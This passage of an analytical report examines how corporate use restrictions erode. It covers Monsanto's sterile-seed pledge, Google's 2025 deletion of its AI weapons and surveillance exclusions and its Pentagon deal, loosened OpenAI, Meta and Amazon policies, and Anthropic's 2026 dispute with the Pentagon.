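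The Ban Terminator Campaign, supported by more than 300 organizations, publicized the change on 21 February 2006. ETC Group (2006) compiled Monsanto's emails from the following week. On 22 February the company's British office insisted that its policy had not changed, but it repeated the words "food crops". As proof it cited the sentence in which Shapiro had declined to rule out future development, but that sentence was about methods that leave seed fertile.

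Lucy Sharratt, the campaign's coordinator, replied that the 1999 letter contained no such limit. She copied her message to Conway, to his successor at the Rockefeller Foundation and to Hugh Grant, Monsanto's chief executive. Two days later Tony Combes, the British office's director of corporate affairs, told her that the pledge covered "all of our agricultural crops". Sharratt replied that the website still mentioned only food crops and asked which version was correct. On 27 February Diane Herndon, Monsanto's director of public policy, apologized for the confusion and confirmed the commitment to "not use genetic engineering methods that result in sterile seeds. Period." Taken literally, this went further than Shapiro's promise, which had covered only commercialization. By 2 March Greenpeace was reporting that Monsanto had restored the original wording.

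Herndon explained that the company had only meant to distinguish sterile seed from trait switches. It is hard to see how the words "in food crops" would do that, because they limit the kind of crop, not the method. Krueger had also described the company's position this way to ETC Group's Hope Shand in January, so the phrase was more than one editor's slip. ETC Group concluded that the change was deliberate. Monsanto's staff may also have misremembered an earlier management's promise, and the British office's misreading of the letter gives this explanation some support.

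Sharratt could not have sued, but she could compare the new wording with a signed letter and involve the foundation that had received it. Monsanto corrected itself within a week, and lost nothing by doing so because it had no sterile seed to sell at the time.

### Monsanto buys into the patent

Monsanto bought Delta & Pine Land in 2007 and with it a share in the original patent. Keeping the pledge now meant not using a technology Monsanto partly owned, which had not clearly been the case before.

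The narrower wording then returned, or had never fully gone away. After the purchase, Genetic Literacy Project quoted Monsanto's "current pledge" as a promise "not to commercialize sterile seed technology in food crops". Monsanto described even its original 1999 commitment in those terms, although Shapiro had set no such limit and Herndon had apologized for the phrase. On its face, this version would have allowed Monsanto to sell sterile cotton seed. The company added that it had no plans or research that would violate the commitment, but that assurance also covered only food crops.

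The original patents have since expired. A US patent filed in June 1995 would normally have run until about 2015, so Monsanto had roughly eight years as part-owner in which it could help keep others from using the invention. After that, other companies were free to use the method described in the 1998 patent, regardless of Monsanto's pledge.

### Bayer's position

Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 for $63 billion and soon dropped the Monsanto name. The Canadian Competition Tribunal's *Consent Agreement* specified that Bayer would buy all of Monsanto's shares. Bayer became the sole owner on 7 June, according to eFeedLink's *Bayer 'completes' conditions for integration with Monsanto* (2018), but could not combine the two businesses until August, when it finished selling assets to satisfy US antitrust authorities. Although this was a share purchase, the pledge was not a contract, so Bayer was free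 to adopt or ignore it.

No known public statement by Bayer repeats the pledge, for food crops or any others, though the company has had obvious occasions to do so. Bayer's brochure *Here are the facts about Agriculture and Nutrition* (2020), first published in November 2018, has a chapter on why companies patent seeds and whether patents make farmers dependent on them. Bayer answers that farmers may use their own seed or buy from others, and that those who replant certified seed must pay a fee. It does not mention sterile seed. Bayer's *Transparency Frequently Asked Questions*, which has a long section on GM crops, does not mention it either.

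Bayer has made a different promise about saved seed. In a chapter on controversies, Bayer's *Genetically Modified Crops* (2023) commits the company not to assert its patents against smallholders who save seed for private, noncommercial use to escape extreme poverty. This promise would be of little use to those farmers if the seed were sterile, so Bayer seems to assume that its seed will remain fertile. But the promise covers only patent enforcement and applies to far fewer people than Shapiro's did, so it does not restate the 1999 pledge. Bayer has not said whether it still stands by that pledge, and its position is unknown. Its silence does not show that it has abandoned the pledge, because there is no sign that it is developing sterile seed.

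### AstraZeneca's pledge and its successor

AstraZeneca, a British drug and chemical company, renounced sterile seed several months before Monsanto. It wrote in February 1999 that it had stopped developing its version of the technology for seed sterilization in 1992, and by June it had told the UN convention that it would not commercialize the technology. According to Pesticide Action Network, RAFI then found that ExSeed, a joint venture between AstraZeneca and Iowa State University, had won a sterility patent in August 1997 on a claim made in 1995. The patent is hard to reconcile with AstraZeneca's statement that it stopped development in 1992, but it does not contradict the promise not to commercialize the technology.

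The pledge faced a change of owner almost at once, when AstraZeneca and the Swiss company Novartis combined their agricultural businesses in 2000 to form Syngenta. Syngenta soon received a sterility patent, according to RAFI's *New Terminator patent goes to Syngenta*. RAFI took this as evidence that sterile seed was moving closer to the market. In January 2002 ETC Group's *New terminator patents* (2002) reported two more, which had gone to Syngenta and DuPont.

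Patents are poor evidence that a company has broken such a pledge. Years can pass between an application and a grant, so Syngenta may have received patents for work that its predecessors had done. A company can also patent an invention to keep it from a rival. Syngenta did not break AstraZeneca's promise merely by holding a patent, just as Monsanto did not break Shapiro's by buying Delta & Pine Land. Both companies had the legal means to develop sterile seed, but neither sold any.

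### Why nobody sold sterile seed

The main obstacle to selling sterile seed must have been something other than Monsanto's pledge, because Delta & Pine Land had made no such pledge and sold none either. It had publicly vowed to commercialize the technology, co-owned three patents on it, had a licence from the USDA from 2001, and remained independent of Monsanto until 2007. The pledge could still have had some indirect effect, since Monsanto was much larger and its refusal may have deprived Delta & Pine Land of a valuable partner.

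One obstacle was that sterility would have duplicated protections that seed companies already had. The American Farm Bureau Foundation for Agriculture's *Can farmers save and replant GMO seeds?* explains that US farmers who buy GM seed sign contracts not to replant it. Monsanto says it sued about 150 farmers over roughly 20 years for breaking such rules, according to Alliance for Science's *10 Myths About GMOs*. Sterile seed would have been most useful in countries where companies could not easily enforce contracts or patents, and in crops that farmers do not usually buy as hybrids. Those countries included many where farmers depended on saved seed and opposition was strongest. The sterility system would also have cost more. *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming*, a 2020 review, notes that it needs inputs from outside the plant and makes the crop harder to propagate.

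The technology may not have worked well enough to sell either. In 1999 Shapiro said it was at least five years from market, and in 2006 Monsanto's British office still called the research "incomplete". The research group EcoNexus argued that nobody had published reliable greenhouse data showing that a complete system worked. A three-gene switch has to work in almost every seed, because any seed in which it fails can be replanted. But it is impossible to tell how much of the lack of progress was due to technical failure and how much to lack of effort, since companies had little reason to finish a product the public had already rejected.

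Governments added legal obstacles. In 2000 the parties to the UN convention recommended against field trials until "appropriate scientific data can justify such testing". This de facto moratorium was not binding, and the United States, home of Monsanto, Delta & Pine Land and DuPont, has never ratified the convention. The industry still lobbied against the moratorium. Before the parties met in Brazil in March 2006, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were supporting case-by-case assessment, according to Down To Earth's *Ban terminator*.

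National bans would have had more force in the countries that imposed them. *Farmer-suicide in India* reports that India's government banned the technology in 1998, which closed a very large market to it before Monsanto made any promise. Brazil may also have had a ban, since Genetic Literacy Project reported that it might become the first country to permit limited use of the technology.

Public opposition probably contributed most, because it helped produce the pledges and the moratorium and reduced the profit a company could expect. *Transgene Bioconfinement*, a 2023 review, attributes the failure to commercialize the system partly to growers' inability to save and reuse the seed. *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* suggests that the controversy made companies wary even of newer methods for containing engineered genes. RAFI had predicted in 1999 that companies would sell sterile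 seed within a few years unless governments acted. Governments did act, so we can't know whether the prediction would have come true.

### Why a cheap promise is weak evidence

Monsanto's years without selling sterile seed are strong evidence that its pledge was binding only if the company would probably have sold some without the pledge. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the pledge would hold against any temptation. If Monsanto had a 95% chance of selling no sterile seed even if it felt free to ignore the pledge, the absence of sales should raise the observer's confidence only to about 51%. If sterile seed had been so profitable that this chance was only 20%, the observer's confidence should rise to about 83%. These numbers are invented, but the evidence on Delta & Pine Land, Syngenta and DuPont suggests that Monsanto was much closer to the first situation.

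The pledge gave campaigners a text to hold Monsanto to in 2006, and it may have discouraged research that would have made sterile seed more tempting later. If so, it kept the company from reaching the point where honoring the pledge would have hurt its business. Whether Monsanto would have honored it then is unknown, because the company never had both a working sterile cotton seed and a country willing to let farmers plant it.

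## Why did Google drop its weapons and surveillance pledges without a new owner?

Sundar Pichai ran Google both when it adopted its list of excluded applications and when it deleted the list on 4 February 2025. He was still in charge in 2026, when Google agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. By the time of the deletion, Google probably had more to lose by keeping the list. Its cloud division was selling AI to armed forces, rivals had comparable models, and a new administration had just taken office in Washington. The old wording had also been loose enough to let Google's military business grow, and no outsider could enforce it.

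### What the 2018 list ruled out

In Google's *AI at Google: our principles*, Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. They began with seven objectives, such as testing systems for safety, and ended with the four exclusions, each qualified. The 2025 revision dropped the two exclusions that named specific uses, weapons and surveillance, but kept the parts that called for judgment.

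| Excluded in 2018 | Qualification | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause "overall harm" | Google could proceed if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | The weighing test now covers all work |
| Weapons and other technologies for injuring people | Only if injury was the "principal purpose or implementation" | Gone |
| Surveillance | Only if it violated "internationally accepted norms" | Gone |
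| Technologies contrary to international law and human rights | Only if that was their "purpose" | Google says its work will "stay consistent with" such principles |

The first item let Google go ahead with a risky technology whenever it judged the benefits large enough. The weapons item was firmer, but it depended on a technology's main purpose. It clearly ruled out a missile-guidance system, but it was unclear whether it ruled out a general image-sorting model that an army later used to choose targets. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and would "actively look for more ways" to help. Google named no treaty or court that could settle which surveillance norms were internationally accepted, so it decided for itself.

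A dispute in 2024 tested this wording. TIME reported that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with militaries. They argued that selling the lab's technology to armies at war broke Google's own rules. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* quotes the company's reply that its contract with the Israeli government was "not directed at" classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The reply, like the 2018 weapons item, was about purpose. It did not address what Israeli forces might do with general-purpose tools once they had them. TIME also noted that the principles had never ruled out military customers.

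The list led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) by Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind over the 2026 agreement.

### Google's case for weighing each project

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, announced the revision in a post. They argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". In place of the list, Google promised to assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and to consider whether the work needed custom development or only widely available technology. Neither consideration was new, and the 2018 principles had already used the second to judge technologies with both harmless and harmful uses.

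Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes the process behind these assessments. Staff follow a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, to govern, map, measure and manage a system's risks. This process may catch dangers that a four-item list misses, but it doesn't rule out weapons contracts in advance, so it can approve or refuse one.

In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said the policy changed because capable models, including Chinese and open-source ones, were now widely available and because "Western democratic values are under threat". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, but said some countries were building them. He trusted Google's committees and senior staff to weigh the trade-offs, saying "We're the same people who we were yesterday."

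Two months later, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) pressed Hassabis about the change. "Nothing's changed about our principles," Hassabis replied, saying the fundamental thing had always been to weigh benefits against harm. That is true of the first item on the 2018 list, but the two items Google removed, on weapons and surveillance, had no weighing test.

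Turner objects that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. Nobody can break a rule that says to decide each case as it comes. But Hassabis told a biographer, in remarks Turner quotes, that writing bright-line principles years ahead is unrealistic "because you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". The weapons pledge partly supports him, because its test of principal purpose is much easier to apply to a guidance system than to a general-purpose model.

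But if Google thought its pledges drew the line in the wrong place, it could have revised them instead of removing them. Hassabis justified the change by telling both interviewers that Google should help defend democracies against cyber and biological attacks. The pledges didn't stand in the way of that work, since Pichai's post expressly allowed military cybersecurity and nothing in it prevented defensive biology. The availability of other models is a better argument, but only for ordinary products. If an army can download a good model for free, Google's refusal to sell it one has little effect, but a refusal to build a custom targeting system could still deny the army a capability.

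### The condition DeepMind set in 2014

Hassabis had once insisted on a much stricter rule than Google's. When Google bought DeepMind, then an independent London laboratory, the terms of the sale ruled out any use of the lab's technology for "military or intelligence purposes", words that Turner attributes to Hassabis in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. As quoted, the condition had no test of principal purpose and no exception for military training or recruitment.

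TIME describes the restriction as an explicit contract clause. When Perrigo told Hassabis that he had signed such a contract, Hassabis did not dispute it. No public copy of the clause is known, and accounts differ on its scope. Engadget says it covered "military or surveillance purposes", while Hassabis says "military or intelligence".

The sale also came with arrangements for oversight. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported at the time that Google had agreed to establish an ethics board. According to 9to5Google's summary of *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's later profile for the Economist's magazine 1843, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave the ethics board sole control of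 any artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human abilities, that DeepMind created. It is unclear whether the military condition was part of this agreement or of the sale contract.

Even a contract clause has little force unless someone is willing to sue over it. The obvious people to sue were the founders and other shareholders who had sold DeepMind, but Google now owned DeepMind and employed the founders who stayed. The engineers who joined later and the public were not parties to the sale. Unless the unpublished text gave the ethics board or someone else a right to enforce the condition, it depended mainly on whether Hassabis would fight his own employer.

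Hassabis did fight for a while over the wider question of DeepMind's independence. He tried to put the lab under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused, according to Turner. Hassabis told his biographer that he then decided to "try leaning into Google rather than leaning out", so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up. This gave him influence, but it also made him a partner in the decisions that the 2014 condition was meant to restrict, and he was the person best placed to invoke that condition.

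TIME writes that the protection "quietly disappeared" after several corporate restructures. No account gives a date or explains whether the parties cancelled the clause, waived it or ignored it. It had lost its practical effect by 2024, when Google was already bundling DeepMind's technology into its cloud software and selling it to governments and militaries. One DeepMind employee told TIME that April, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more".

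A change of chief executive may have mattered here. Larry Page ran Google when it bought DeepMind, and Pichai took over in 2015, so Pichai inherited the 2014 condition but not the 2018 list. However, there is no evidence that Page would have kept the condition, and Hassabis, who had demanded it, was there throughout.

### What had changed by 2025

Google's cloud business sold computing and AI services to governments, which gave the company a commercial reason to loosen its rules. TIME described a growing dispute between that business and at least some people in the AI lab. Once DeepMind's models were part of a standard cloud product, a rule against military use would have required Google to withhold a product it was already selling, rather than turn down one project, as it had with Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme.

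Restraint had also damaged Google's standing with the Pentagon. In a passage that Turner reproduces, the New York Times reported in March 2026 that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 and they worried that it might back out again.

The timing suggests a possible political motive. Google revised its principles about two weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Fortune noted that Trump had by then rescinded an order from Joe Biden that required safety practices for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, suggested that the company feared the new administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons. He said he was speculating and had no inside information.

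Politics can explain when Google dropped its pledges better than why it moved toward military work. Google was already selling DeepMind's technology to militaries in 2024, under Biden and with the list of pledges still in place. This looks like strategic drift, in which Google changed its business first and its written principles later. The new administration may have made it easier to admit the change in public, or riskier not to. The government's open threats against an AI company came a year after Google deleted the pledges, so they cannot have caused the deletion, but they help explain what Google signed in 2026.

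### From prototypes to classified networks

In July 2025, five months after the revision, the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The news site The Intercept sued for the records and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for uses ranging from "warfighting" and automated decisions to logistics and intelligence. All four agreements called for the company and the department to share information with each other.

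These papers show that Google was doing custom development for the military, which the 2018 list would at least have required it to examine item by item. They do not show that Google had given up every limit, since Anthropic signed one of the same contracts and kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

The department then set out to remove such restrictions. According to Turner, a memo of 9 January 2026 gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic refused, and in late February Trump announced that the department would stop working with it, as Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) recounts. Google now had to consider both the sales it would lose by refusing and what the government might do in response.

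In late April, reports emerged that Google had signed a classified agreement. On 1 May the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The others included OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so the Pentagon would still have had suppliers if Google had refused.

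The terms of Google's classified agreement are less certain than those of the 2025 contract. Biddle obtained OpenAI's paperwork for classified networks but was still waiting for Google's in September. The known terms come from an April press report that Turner quotes. According to the report, the Pentagon could use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google had to help adjust safety filters at the government's request. The parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google got no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

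Turner reads "should not" as non-binding, which is plausible, since contracts that forbid something usually say "shall not" or "may not". Even if binding, the clause would have allowed autonomous weapons with whatever oversight counted as appropriate. But without the full contract, outsiders can't rule out that another clause strengthens the limits.

The 2018 list might not have blocked this agreement either. Google's Gemini models can write a payroll program or summarize a report, so it would be hard to argue that their principal purpose is to injure people. But Google had also promised not to "deploy" AI in weapons, and it cannot be sure of keeping such a promise after giving up its say over how the models are used.

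Secrecy also makes the test that replaced the list hard to apply, because Google must know roughly what a customer is doing to weigh benefits against harms. Google's management assured staff that providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. Turner doubts that this arrangement lets Google see what happens on a classified network, and guesses that the models run on government servers with no connection back to the company. If so, Google can assess a customer when they sign the contract, but not how the customer uses the models afterward.

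One episode supports case-by-case review. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among those selected. According to the report that Turner quotes, Bloomberg News saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, while Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". The review had stopped a weapons project even though Google no longer had a list of banned uses. But Google had entered the contest first, and the old pledge on weapons would have given its staff a simple reason not to.

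### Why the staff could not repeat 2018

Employees had been the only real enforcers of Google's restraint. In 2018 thousands signed the petition against Maven and dozens resigned, according to Kelleher, and Google gave way. In 2026 Google kept its classified deal despite employee opposition. More than 600 employees signed a letter against it. Fortune (2026) reported that members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind then voted 98% in favour of a bid to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using Google's AI.

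Protesters in 2018 had an easier goal, because Maven was a single project that Google could drop without losing much else. By 2026, protesters wanted Google to give up a class of customer, when most of its rivals had accepted the same terms and the one that refused was being punished for it.

Turner concluded early that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, so he looked for one person it could not do without. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and DeepMind as an organization had also signed it. About 250 employees petitioned Dean to stop any deal without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google went ahead with a deal anyway, and Turner infers that Dean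 never threatened to leave, though he acknowledges this is a guess.

Turner also drafted a 25-page alternative. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred AI from profiling people who were not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would have advised on contracts, and Google could not have dissolved it without advance notice and disclosure of any unresolved breaches. Turner included that rule so that nobody could weaken the body as quietly as Google had weakened the 2018 principles. Hassabis passed the draft to senior policy staff, but Turner says they never gave a verdict.

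Much of this account comes only from Turner, a participant. The New York Times independently reported the petition and the Pentagon's unease about Google employees signing the brief, but only Turner describes what happened to his draft and how senior managers assured him that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. He declined to quote private conversations and told readers to weigh his descriptions accordingly. He was also campaigning against the agreement, so he had reason to see bad faith where management may have been slow or divided.

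Other people who left gave similar reasons. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, said that management had "lost its moral compass". *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported his resignation in June, the month Turner left. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her objection to technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Better contract language would not have met her objection, which was to the business itself. According to EconoTimes, the BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to leave. The departures were few for a company of Google's size, and they came after the agreement,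 too late to be used as a threat.

DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026, three months after the Pentagon's announcement. Hassabis gave up daily management to become the lab's chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over under Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean left to start a company in which Google would invest, and said the company would have more freedom to pursue science. Fortune (2026) listed the fight over defence contracts among the lab's troubles that year, along with delayed models and the loss of prominent researchers, but neither Hassabis nor Dean gave the contracts as a reason.

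If Google had adopted Turner's plan, the chief scientist would have appointed the review body, and someone new would have held that post within months. Kavukcuoglu inherited the 2018 autonomous-weapons pledge that DeepMind itself had signed. Turner complained that, as of July, the leaders who had signed it had neither renounced it nor explained how it fitted with the Pentagon agreement.

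## How do other companies' use restrictions weaken under the same owners?

OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have also limited what customers may do with their products, and each limit later became looser or less clear, even though nobody had bought the company. Most of these changes were smaller than Google's deletion. A company replaced a phrase, exempted one group of customers, or interpreted its own words more narrowly than the public had.

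### A specific ban becomes a general duty

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". It kept weapons as an example but dropped "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change two days later.

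The two wordings differ most for military work that injures nobody directly. An army that used ChatGPT to process procurement orders broke the old rule, but under the new one it could argue that it was harming no one. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law", and pointed out that much weapons work is lawful. A general rule against harm also gives OpenAI more discretion, because it has to decide what counts as harm. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to say whether the new rule covered all military use. The old ban may have been weak too, since OpenAI had refused in 2023 to say whether it would enforce it.

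OpenAI did not announce the deletion. It rewrote the whole page, saying it wanted the document to be "clearer" and "more readable". Felix later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Army Technology, a spokesperson said it "was not clear" that the old policy allowed such projects. The DARPA explanation is more informative than the readability one because in it OpenAI conceded that it wanted to do work the old wording might have forbidden.

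OpenAI later turned the general duty into a system of permissions. By October 2025, its *Usage policies* prohibited "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, requires approval for law enforcement too and bans weapons work in more detail than the 2024 version did. But it lets the company grant partners "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions", so an outsider can't tell from the policy alone what a particular army may do.

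### An exception for favoured customers

Meta kept its ban on military use of Llama, a family of AI models that anyone can download, but exempted the US government. Llama's acceptable use policy, as quoted by NDTV, prohibited espionage and use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen and Palantir. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* described this as an exception to the policy.

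Unlike OpenAI, Meta announced its policy change. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that responsible uses of open models "promote global security" and help the United States in the race for AI leadership. This explains why Meta would favour American users, but not why it had previously considered military use unacceptable or what had changed.

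The exception weakened the ban more than it appears to, because the United States spends more on its military than any other country and was therefore the largest likely military customer. Meta also had little power to enforce the ban on the armies it still covered, because anyone who has downloaded Llama can copy it and pass it on.

### A rule that stays with one product

Many restrictions apply to a named product, so a company that releases another version has to decide whether the old rule covers it. For example, Meta wrote both its policy and the exception to it for Llama, so a new family of models would need its own rules.

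Anthropic wrote different rules for different versions of its Claude models. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Someone who read only the commercial policy could easily have misjudged what the military was allowed to do with Claude. Anthropic kept two limits for its military customers throughout, and it did not replace a restricted product with an unrestricted one, which would be a clearer case of weakening restrictions.

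A company can avoid the problem by writing one policy for everything it sells. According to its changelog, OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it adopted "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services".

### A pause without an end date

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, several companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police. IBM was the first to do so. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress, and the company said it would stop selling the technology for the foreseeable future, according to Fortune (2020). TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* reports that IBM also halted research and development. Microsoft imposed a moratorium the same month, according to Globus Studio's *Amazon stands firm on sale of facial-recognition technology to FBI despite moratorium*.

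Amazon barred the police from using Rekognition, its face-matching service, for one year, hoping this would "give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Civil rights groups had been asking for a halt since 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union found that Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots. Amazon disputed that test. From the start, the pause exempted groups that search for trafficked and abused children. It also covered only Rekognition. Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police* reported that campaigners were already pressing Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, to follow.

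Amazon's one-year pause on police use of its facial recognition software was a modest promise, but it was easy to check. In May 2021 the company extended the pause "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021), without saying why or for how long (Associated Press, *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*). The extension shut the police out for longer, but Amazon could now resume sales on any day without breaking its word, because it had set neither a minimum length for the pause nor a condition for ending it. IBM's "foreseeable future" wording had the same weakness from the start.

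When a pause has an end date, the company must decide in public whether to renew it, and may choose not to. An open-ended pause has the advantage that it can last simply because nobody wants the bad publicity of lifting it. That may have happened at Amazon, which is not known to have lifted its pause. In 2024 the company still maintained that it had kept its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, although a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that it had sold Rekognition to UK police. Rekognition remains on sale, though AWS closed two of its features to new customers in April 2026, including one that analyses streaming video, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*.

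### A word changes its meaning

Amazon has also said that the FBI's use of Rekognition does not violate the moratorium, according to Globus Studio. This could mean that Amazon does not count the FBI as "police", even though it is a law enforcement agency. Or the moratorium may apply only to Rekognition's face comparison feature, which Amazon said in 2024 it did not let police use. An agency could still use the service to find objects and text in images. If so, Amazon's promise is narrower than much of the public thought, since they believed it covered the whole service.

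OpenAI published part of the agreement it signed with the Pentagon in February 2026, which makes the wording easier to examine. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which is that OpenAI's technology may not be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract, however, allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, this clause does not prohibit the use.

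The Pentagon also writes some of those rules itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the department's directive on autonomous weapons. This requirement does not oblige the secretary to get permission for the change.

OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. But in the published weapons clause, only the directive is cited with a date, and that citation is in a sentence about testing. OpenAI's technical safeguards are a better answer. The company supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and keeps cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. If these safeguards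 work as described, they prevent some uses that the clause would allow.

OpenAI also tightened one of its definitions. The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left open what constraints would be enough. On 2 March the company announced new language against intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sources.

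### Anthropic refuses to drop two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them. It kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, and the two sides traded emails and draft clauses for three months. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop both bans. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the bans.

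Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

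Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons is less firm than its limit on mass domestic surveillance. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help make them more reliable, so Anthropic might well drop that limit if the technology improved. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that better models would not remove.

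The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technologically nor see directly how the military used the model. Anthropic's restraint consisted of refusing to sign a contract without those limits.

President Trump responded to the refusal by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they took full effect. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) cites an official who said that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved elsewhere by September. The government's lawyers pointed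 out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime, but the judge replied that an early injunction had shielded the company from most of the harm.

Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of commitment than Monsanto's years without selling sterile seed, because Anthropic had a willing buyer and a product that worked. But Anthropic's founders still run the company, so we can't yet tell from this case whether a successor would make the same sacrifice.

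### The courts split

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after the designation became final, Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a deal.

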